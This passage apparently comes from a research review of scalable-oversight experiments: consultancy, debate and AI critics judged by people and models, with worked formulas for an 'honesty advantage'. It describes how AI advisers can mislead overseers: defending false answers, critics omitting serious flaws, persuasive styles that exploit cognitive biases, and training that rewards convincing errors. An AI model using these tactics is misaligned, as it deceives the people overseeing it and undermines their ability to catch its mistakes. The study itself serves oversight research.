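Recchia and colleagues used the transcripts to count the messages people sent before each answer. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation, although resetting was supposed to expose the model's mistakes. In a replication with a stronger model, Recchia and colleagues found a wider gap in message counts, with an average of 3.61 before a correct answer and 5.80 before a wrong one.

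This pattern fits the strategy described earlier of answering when sure and otherwise deferring to the model. The pattern would be surprising if cross-examination had produced most of the gains.

The published averages allow a rough check of whether this rule could explain the whole gain. Someone who knows 43 answers out of 100 and guesses at the other 57, with four options each, will get about 57 right, as Bowman's participants did alone. If this person instead copies the model on those 57 questions, and the model is right 57% of the time on them too, copying adds about 33 correct answers to the 43, for a total of 76, close to the actual 75.4%.

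So this person beats both the model and their own unaided score by about 18 points, even though they accept all of the model's roughly 24 wrong answers on the copied questions. If the model argued for a wrong answer every time, the person would score 43%, 14 points worse than working alone.

The close match is partly luck. Accounting for models' tendency to do worse on questions that people find hard would lower the prediction, while using the best prompting method would raise it to about 80%. But the calculation shows that people could have gained this much without catching any of the model's mistakes.

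In general, if the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of questions, the rule gives:

Accuracy = k + (1 − k)·m

Lead over the model = k·(1 − m)

The table keeps k at 43% and improves the model.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy under the rule | Lead over the model | Uplift over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points | 18 points |
| 75% | 86% | 11 points | 28 points |
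| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 37 points |
| 99% | 99% | 0.4 points | 42 points |

The person's contribution shrinks because the model makes fewer mistakes that the person could have avoided. Uplift keeps growing, so a study that reported only uplift would make oversight look better as the person became less useful. The lead falls to zero once the model knows everything the person knows. The formula overstates even the small leads, because it assumes that the model is as likely to be wrong about things the person knows as about things the person doesn't know.

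The message counts are weaker evidence for the rule than they appear, because hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The same pattern would appear even if every message helped a little. Also, someone who just deferred would need only one message, but people sent more than four on average even before correct answers, so many of them were evidently trying to check something, whether or not it worked.

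The pattern did not appear on QuALITY. People sent 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before wrong ones, and the replication found no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues explain that the rule would not have helped much there, because people had no time to read the story and find the answer themselves. The uplift was still larger on QuALITY than on MMLU.

The participants' notes suggest that they managed it by checking the model's claims against the story, which the model could not change. Some asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. Others searched the story for names or objects the model had mentioned. Like the quoted evidence in the study by Jain and colleagues, this checking guards against invented passages but not against omitted ones.

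### When people know almost nothing about the subject

Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments, on topics chosen so that participants could not rely much on what they already knew. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and people working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

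They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, using tips from Bowman's participants. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and gave each person three that it had got right and one that it had got wrong, so its accuracy on each person's questions was 75%. After talking to it, people were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had copied the model's original answers.

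Half the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. They answered 73% of questions correctly, which was not significantly different from the model alone. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. The model got only one question in four wrong, so even a fairly large improvement on those questions had little effect on the average.

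Recchia and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the honesty advantage for all participants combined. People were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, so w_F was about 0.63. By subtraction, they were right on about 82% of the other questions, so w_T was about 0.82. The honesty advantage was therefore about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for people working alone.

The researchers read the conversations behind those 72 correct answers. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer, although it had got the question wrong beforehand. In another 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A deliberate liar would avoid contradictions, and a consistently wrong model would not produce any. In the worst case, if all 40 of those answers had been wrong, w_F would have been about 0.83 and the honesty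 advantage would have disappeared.

The second experiment gave people access to the web and much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability for each possible answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

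Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, the group did about 1,700 hours of research and was no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. The group was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but its results give no sign that GPT-4 helped. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

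Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a false answer after looking into it. Participants' notes suggest that their confidence rose because many of them found nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4 and took this as a reason to trust it more. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct after finding no conflicting information.

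Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but the evidence against a wrong answer may also have been hard for non-experts to find or understand. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer first.

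People who received the list of suggestions moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the list, while the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, did about equally well with or without it.

### Comparing new methods with open consultancy

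Kenton and colleagues noted that random consultancy is a weak baseline, and Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy instead. The control group in Recchia and colleagues' study had a simple version of open consultancy, since everyone read GPT-4's own answer.

The researchers argue that people who supervise a highly capable model will often know or be able to guess what it thinks, and will tend to believe it before any oversight method begins. An experiment that starts them off neutral is less realistic because it leaves out this bias. Open consultancy is also harder to beat, because people can do well just by trusting a mostly accurate model. The researchers knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model as the adviser.

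This is a good standard for uplift, because a method is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy if it leaves people less accurate than they would be if they just read the model's answer. But when the adviser is right 75% of the time, the comparison depends mostly on how often people accept correct answers. Beating open consultancy therefore would not show that people could resist a dishonest model.

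A stricter form of open consultancy would come closer to testing the effect of incentives. Recchia and colleagues trace the term to a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which the model chooses a side, argues for it, and is trained to convince the judge. Its wrong answers would then come with the arguments that had worked best in training. Recchia and colleagues left out this training, as Kenton and colleagues had, so their participants faced ordinary mistakes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even so, neither the list of suggestions nor the arguments for both sides raised overall accuracy.

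### Critics that point out flaws

Another approach is to train an AI model as a critic that reads an answer and lists its faults for a human judge. Two OpenAI projects tested this with people. Their models are several generations old, so the catch rates are out of date, but the experimental designs are still useful.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers wrote an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one, and recorded the flaw they had hidden. Other labelers listed all the flaws they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw eight AI critiques that they could use, edit or ignore.

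Labelers working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with the AI critiques. Even with the critiques, labelers missed more than half of the flaws.

The extra critiques could also have led people to make false objections. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers'. But assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Saunders and colleagues add that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one, in which case a critic could also deceive people by making a true claim look false.

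In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code instead of summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python programs that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors tested their bugs on an AI critic and tried to make ones that it missed at least one time in three. This made the bugs closer to the best available lie than errors written in a single attempt, although the contractors were trying to fool an AI critic and not a person.

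The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4, which they called CriticGPT, to find such bugs. Human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

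Both models invented bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them invented fewer bugs than the models alone but more than people alone. Their reviews were more thorough than those by unaided people, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was filtering out bad criticism.

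Filtering matters because a critic that makes more comments finds more real bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made, but they did not know which balance between the two would be best for training other models.

The researchers also had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers, mostly to non-coding tasks, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person checked the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% apparently isn't limited to them. There was also no answer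 key to show which raters were right.

An experiment in the paper's appendix did have an answer key, so it measured the judges' accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its automatic tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and it could not find the remaining bugs. In a separate task, the critics did help with bugs that contractors had inserted.

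### A critic that leaves out a flaw

Both projects used critics trained to find flaws. Neither tested a critic that deliberately leaves out a serious flaw it has found, but some results suggest how people might fare against one.

The labelers in the summary experiment found only 27% of the hidden flaws by themselves. They might do even worse with a critic that listed real but minor faults and omitted the serious one, because a long list makes a review look complete. The mammogram readers in the previous section missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. The code reviewers' behavior is also consistent with this risk, since they added few comments to those CriticGPT had already made.

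A critic that occasionally withheld a flaw would hardly change the averages. If it withheld the hidden flaw in one summary out of ten, and people did as well on those summaries as they would have alone, they would find about 43% of the flaws overall instead of 45%. Saunders and colleagues report a standard error of five points, so their experiment could not have detected this difference.

A critic can also learn to leave out errors without any intention to deceive. McAleese and colleagues found that training taught CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The way its critiques were rated probably explains this. The contractors who rated them had usually inserted a bug themselves, so they knew when CriticGPT had missed it. Training therefore strongly rewarded CriticGPT for reporting the kinds of bug that contractors tended to insert. But a critic isn't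 penalized for ignoring an error the rater doesn't know about, and it may be penalized for a correct comment that the rater thinks is made up.

Saunders and colleagues looked for signs that a model recognises flaws it does not report. They trained it to write critiques and to judge whether a summary had any flaws, then used each ability to choose the better of two summaries. The model's judgments led to better choices than its critiques did, and larger models did not close the gap. The model may therefore have detected flaws that it left out of its critiques. It may also have used clues unrelated to any specific flaw, such as the writing style of a careless labeler.

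McAleese and colleagues tried something similar with code, training separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. This kind of test can therefore miss bugs that critics are able to find, so a detector's failure to flag a bug doesn't show that a silent critic was unaware of it.

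A direct test would compare people with an honest critic, people with a critic told to omit the hidden flaw, and people with no critic. If the second group found the hidden flaw less often than the third, the critic's omission would be falsely reassuring people. Researchers could then vary how many minor faults the critic reports, to see whether a longer list makes the missing one harder to notice.

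## Debates in which one side must defend a false answer

Researchers can test how judges cope with a dishonest assistant by instructing an adviser to defend a false answer. Each question has one true and one false answer. In random consultancy, a single adviser defends whichever answer a coin toss selects. In debate, two advisers defend opposing answers. The advisers are people in some experiments and language models in others.

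About half of the arguments are for false answers, so these experiments measure w_F much better than trials of ordinary assistance do. The advisers also argue to win, unlike a diagnostic program that happens to be wrong. Researchers have mostly used the design to test whether debate works better than consultancy. The answer depends on the kind of consultancy and on how much the judge can see.

### What the honest side's win rate measures

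Call the adviser with the true answer the honest side, and suppose it wins a share p of debates. The false answer wins only when the honest side loses, so w_T is p and w_F is 1 − p. The honesty advantage is then twice the accuracy minus one, as in random consultancy:

G = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

However, changing q affects the two protocols very differently. Suppose one debater chooses its side and picks the truth nine times in ten. Its opponent gets the true answer in the tenth debate, so every debate still has one true case and one false one, and accuracy stays at p. In consultancy, accuracy normally rises as the consultant becomes more honest. Debate may therefore be more accurate than random consultancy but less accurate than consultancy with a consultant who usually tells the truth.

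Even with q at one half, comparing debate with consultancy mixes the effect of hearing both sides with the effect of the debaters replying to each other. When a consultant argues for the false answer, the judge hears no case for the true one. A debate judge always hears both cases, so debate would have an advantage even if the debaters never replied to each other.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell faint signals from noise, predicts the size of this head start. Suppose each argument makes an impression of some strength on the judge, and true arguments make a stronger impression on average, by d standard deviations. A judge who hears one argument has to decide whether it is strong enough to believe. A judge who hears both only has to pick the stronger. If the impressions are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the acceptance rates in consultancy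 determine d, and d determines accuracy with both arguments:

d = z(w_T) − z(w_F)

Accuracy with both sides = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse. A judge who accepts 74% of true claims and 26% of false ones is right 74% of the time in random consultancy. d is then about 1.29, so the same judge should be right about 82% of the time after hearing both sides.

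Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting the debaters respond to each other, using a language model as the judge. They added a "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for different answers without responding to each other. On the easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over one consultant came from hearing both sides. On the harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so hearing both sides accounted for about five points of the lead and the exchange between debaters for about four.

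If the judge had no bias towards accepting or rejecting claims, the formula predicts 81% and 59% for two consultants. The prediction is close to the actual result on the easier questions and a little low on the harder ones.

### Arguments about a short story

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and three quotations from the story. The writers had an incentive to make wrong answers convincing, because they earned 50 cents whenever a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, but only 10 cents for a right one.

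The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the researchers' tests for a tempting mistake. Workers got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% with the story, the quotations and the arguments. Selected evidence helped but reasoning added nothing, as in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

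The arguments affected people's judgments, but not in a useful way. Every ten extra words raised an answer's chance of winning by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra quotation raised it by about four, even though arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for false ones. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

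The arguments may have failed because they never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which added a written rebuttal to each argument. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds, and let them abstain. With only the story and quotations, judges were right on 74.8% of questions and wrong on 17.5%. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right on 72.2% and wrong on 20.7%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that rebuttals helped.

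Michael and colleagues instead showed the judge only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the story. The debaters, most of whom belonged to New York University's debate team, read the whole story. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The stories were obscure science fiction, so judges started out knowing almost nothing about them. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

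Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human adviser. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the group of participants changed over time.

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If the coin tosses came out about even, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. This makes G about 0.48 in consultancy, compared with 0.68 in debate.

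Given those two acceptance rates, the signal-detection formula predicts 84% accuracy for a judge who hears both sides, which is exactly what debate achieved. The experiment therefore can't show that rebuttal helped, but it can't rule that out either, because each debater had only half as much space per round as a consultant, and the threat of exposure may have discouraged some lies. The same acceptance rates imply that a consultant who told the truth more than about 86% of the time would have matched debate.

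The reasons for the judges' errors favour debate over consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would happen more often with a better liar. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had overlooked evidence it could have used, which should happen less often as debaters improve. In at least one debate, however, the debater defending the true answer decided that a deliberate lie was the best way to win.

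Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the judges were in their mistakes. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Without that penalty, the consultancy judges would still have done no better than a judge who always said 50%, even though they were right 74% of the time.

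When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate no longer made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time after a consultancy. They rejected GPT-4's answer in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the false answer, but accepted it in only 74% of those in which it defended the true one. Its honesty advantage was therefore 0.61, higher than that of the human consultants. Because GPT-4 was a poor liar, this difference doesn't show that judges handle dishonest AI better than dishonest people.

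If judges kept accepting GPT-4's claims at the same rates, they would be right only about 75% of the time with a GPT-4 consultant that was honest in 90% of cases. They would be right more often with one that lied in half of cases.

Debates between language models improved quickly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden story with newer models as debaters, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, a G of 0.76. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This is the most encouraging result in this line of work for the theory that lies are harder to defend than to refute, though the task let debaters prove that a quotation was real.

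### How much depends on the hidden text

Hiding the story from the judge makes a large uplift easy to get. The judge starts at about 50% accuracy, so almost any reliable information helps, and debaters who can quote the story will inevitably supply some. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the text themselves and gained nothing from the arguments. Hiding the text also makes G easier to measure, because a judge with no prior knowledge starts with an honesty advantage of zero, so anything above that comes from the debate. But the software that checks quotations stops liars from inventing evidence, which is one of their main options.

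Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far the results carry over to other tasks. They replaced the human judges with language models, which let them run nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, then Google's strongest model, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

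Debate beat random consultancy on every task. Against a judge working alone, the results were much weaker:

| Task and judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Hidden text, three stronger judges | Better |
| Hidden text, weakest judge (Gemma 7B) | No better |
| No hidden text, GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| No hidden text, Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| No hidden text, weakest judge (Gemma 7B) | Worse |
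| No hidden text, same model as the debaters | Worse |
| Questions with images | No clear difference |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text. If the text is available and the judge has time to read it, giving it to the judge is better than staging a debate about it. The tasks without hidden text are closer to the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve, where the judge lacks ability and not just access to the text. On these tasks, the two judges that Kenton and colleagues considered most informative gained little or nothing.

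Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy without running new conversations. For each random consultancy, they worked out which answer the model would have given by itself, and they kept only the conversations in which it had argued for that answer. They did the same for debates, treating the debater arguing for the model's preferred answer as the one that had chosen its side.

The false answers in this set are the model's own mistakes. Judges accepted them about as readily as its correct answers, so the honesty advantage was close to zero. In the debates, judges were much better at rejecting the model's mistakes but somewhat worse at accepting its correct answers.

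On tasks with hidden texts, overall accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy when a coin toss chose the side, but lower when the model chose. On the other tasks, the two were about equal. Only the mix of true and false claims had changed, not the judges or the transcripts, which is why random consultancy is a weak baseline.

The comparison is slightly unfair to debate. The debates came from the earlier experiment, so judges did not know which answer the model preferred. A judge who knew that, and knew the model was usually right, could combine this information with the arguments and do better than judges did under either protocol here.

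### Claims about COVID-19

The same weakness affects a later experiment with people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which had scientific sources to cite. There were 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions.

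Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate, and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues present this as a ten-point advantage for debate. They also published their consultancy results according to whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed beforehand, so it is possible to recover the acceptance rates:

| | Consultant defends the truth | Consultant defends a falsehood |
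|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 218 | 230 |
| Judge agreed before the conversation | 135 (61.9%) | 90 (39.1%) |
| Judge agreed after the conversation | 183 (83.9%) | 144 (62.6%) |

Debate protected people against false claims better than consultancy did. The honesty advantage was about 40 points after debate and 21 after consultancy, though each figure is uncertain by at least eight points either way.

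The middle row shows why consultancy had no effect on accuracy. Judges began with an honesty advantage of 23 points because of what they already believed. GPT-4o then raised agreement by about 22 points when it was right and about 23 when it was wrong, much as the live suggestions did for the doctors in Madrid. Honest consultants persuaded 75% of the judges who had disagreed with them, while dishonest ones persuaded only 51%. But more judges started out right than wrong, so dishonest consultants had more people to persuade.

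*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that prior knowledge provides much of people's protection against false arguments. Models' true and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, true arguments also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI than when it was human, possibly because the AI was more persuasive in general.

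Now suppose that GPT-4o had argued for the truth 90% of the time and that people had accepted its claims at the same rates:

0.9 × 0.839 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.626) = 0.79

Judges would have been right 79% of the time in consultancy, nine percentage points more often than in debate. Consultancy becomes more accurate than debate once the consultant is honest about 70% of the time, even though a lie still succeeds 63% of the time in consultancy, compared with 30% in debate.

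Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, at 15 points, compared with five for sceptics. Both groups were about equally accurate in debate, at 71% and 69%. The difference arose in consultancy, where mainstream judges believed 71% of the false claims and sceptics 53%. Mainstream judges also believed slightly more of the true claims, 86% against 82%, so they would have been the more accurate group if the consultant had been honest 90% of the time.

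Real judges would probably trust a reliable adviser more than one who is wrong half the time. If both acceptance rates rose by eight points, accuracy at q = 0.9 would be about 86%, but lies would succeed 71% of the time. The estimates of 79% for accuracy and 63% for successful lies may therefore both be too low.

A model that picked its own side would also make different mistakes, because it would defend false answers that it found plausible. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* raises the possibility that models argue more persuasively for positions they already lean towards, which could raise both w_T and w_F. The recomputation shows how much debate's ten-point lead depends on the coin toss, but it doesn't predict how people would do with a chatbot.

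Hearing both sides explains much of that lead too. From these acceptance rates, the signal-detection formula predicts 68% accuracy for judges who see both arguments, close to the 70% achieved in debate. The prediction is probably a little high, because judges assessed both arguments using the same prior beliefs and so did not form independent impressions of them. Rebuttals may therefore have added more than two points.

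### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports a much larger improvement. Across its human experiments, 507 people judged statements about scientific developments unfamiliar to most people, such as artificial embryo models and mirror-image molecules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words, and no text was hidden from the judges.

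The main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate. Their accuracy rose 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is more than twice the gain Rahman and colleagues found, but 57.6% corresponds to a G of only 0.15.

Both can be true because of how the researchers chose the judges and questions. Before the debate, they asked each person about the general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and kept roughly equal numbers who answered correctly and incorrectly. They had also written each false statement to follow from the false general belief. Someone who thought supersonic airliners never existed would doubt that the United States had restricted them. People with a false general belief therefore did far worse than chance at the start, which left them a lot of room to improve.

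| Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | Uplift | G after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% | +8.5 | 0.40 |
| False general belief (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% | +24.4 | −0.11 |
| All 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 0.15 |
| Rahman and colleagues, all debates | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 | 0.40 |

The group with the largest uplift has a negative honesty advantage. Even after the debate, these people picked the false side more often than the true one, so a debater who knew their beliefs would do better by lying. A study that recruited only this group would report a very large uplift from a protocol that rewards dishonesty. A study that recruited only people with true beliefs would find an uplift and a G close to those of Rahman and colleagues.

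Some uplift would appear even if the debates had conveyed nothing. If they had left all 92 people so confused that they flipped a coin, accuracy would have risen to 50%, a gain of nearly nine points with a G of zero. But confusion alone would have led people who were right at first and people who were wrong at first to switch at similar rates. Instead, 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one, which suggests that the debates did more than confuse people.

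Two further groups, about 230 people in total, read similar debates before discussing them with other judges. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and four in the other, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so ten points may be a better estimate of the uplift than 16. The corresponding G is 0.17. The discussions then made people more confident but hardly more accurate.

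Consultancy had a similar effect on confidence. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. This group's initial accuracy happened to be ten points higher than the debate group's, so comparing the changes in accuracy overstates debate's advantage. The groups' final accuracy differed by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

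The results with AI judges were much less favourable. When the judges were given no instruction about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, and a well-written case for the wrong answer is mainly a source of error for a judge who knows the right one.

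The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude slightly further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one, though both changes were small enough to be chance. With a false belief, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%, so the effect varies a lot between models. The instructions may have worked more as orders to defend a view than as beliefs that an argument could change. Rahman and colleagues had found the opposite of the paper's overall pattern. Their AI judges, given the backgrounds and opinions of the human participants, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

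### Winning by style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested whether presentation alone could change the verdict in a debate. A language model wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had it rewrite one side's speeches in styles that appeal to known biases in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. The rewritten side could be either the honest or the dishonest one.

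Each of 369 participants read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards whichever side used it (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the rewritten side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

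These judges favored the honest side only slightly, as they were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, or about 52% on average. A drop of 8.6 points is therefore enough to make the incentive favor lying. A plain honest debater who would otherwise win 52% of the time would win only about 43% against a stylish liar, for a G of about −0.13.

The honest side could use the same styles, but the experiment never let both sides use them at once, so it can't show whether the effects would cancel out. If they did, the honesty advantage would return to its low starting point, but a debater who refused to use these styles would lose to one who used them.

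The 22-point gap between speaking first and speaking second may have little to do with speaking order. The experiment used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The same gap would appear if the culprits were more obvious in the two stories where the honest side spoke first.

The 8.6 points also depend on how the debates were selected. The researchers showed every rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched towards the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise they had the model write another version. The figure therefore overstates the effect of an average attempt at the same styles. But a capable liar would do something similar, trying several versions on substitute judges and keeping those that work. People were vulnerable to arguments selected this way, even though the selection used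 only AI judges.

### Liars who follow instructions

That brief search is unusual. In most of these experiments, the dishonest adviser was a model given a false answer and told to defend it. Kenton and colleagues point out that their models had been trained for honesty, which may have made them worse at the dishonest role. GPT-4's 13% success rate as a lying consultant may reflect that handicap more than the judges' skill. The human consultants, who succeeded 40% of the time when lying, had a motive to improve because they competed on leaderboards, and a chance to learn because they found out after every session whether they had fooled the judge. Even so, Michael and colleagues accept that their debaters may have missed some winning dishonest strategies.

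Like the persuaders in the earlier quiz, an instructed liar can't choose when to lie. It can't save its lies for the judges most likely to believe them, such as the 45 people who still favoured the false side after a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its results concern average cases, not the worst claims an adversary could reach.

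Some experiments made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the strongest. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often. Kenton and colleagues chose the best of four arguments and saw no substantial change in accuracy. But this method only selects among arguments an instructed model would have written anyway, whereas a model trained on thousands of verdicts can learn which false claims its judge fails to catch, including kinds no researcher thought to ask for.

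## Experiments that train the assistant to win the judge's approval

In the debates just described, researchers told a model which answer to defend. In these experiments, the model can give any answer and is rewarded when the judge approves, which makes similar answers more likely. The researchers use an answer key to compare approval with correctness. If approval keeps rising while correctness stalls or falls, the model is being rewarded for something other than the truth.

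Training an assistant to win the judge's approval is the closest available test of the assistant's incentives, because training searches for whatever the judge rewards. But a model may stay honest only because training stopped before it found a lie that works. These experiments can therefore show that a reward favours falsehood more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

The judge's approval rate, R, depends on three quantities from the earlier formulas:

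R = q·w_T + (1 − q)·w_F

Training can therefore raise approval by making more answers correct, by making correct answers more convincing, or by making wrong answers more convincing. For small changes:

ΔR ≈ G·Δq + q·Δw_T + (1 − q)·Δw_F

Suppose half the answers are correct and G is 0.14. Getting ten more answers right out of 100 raises approval by only 1.4 points, while making wrong answers ten points more convincing raises it by five. So training can still produce more convincing errors when the honesty advantage is positive. An experiment shows that training traded correct answers for approval only if q falls below a level the model had already reached.

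### Human judges

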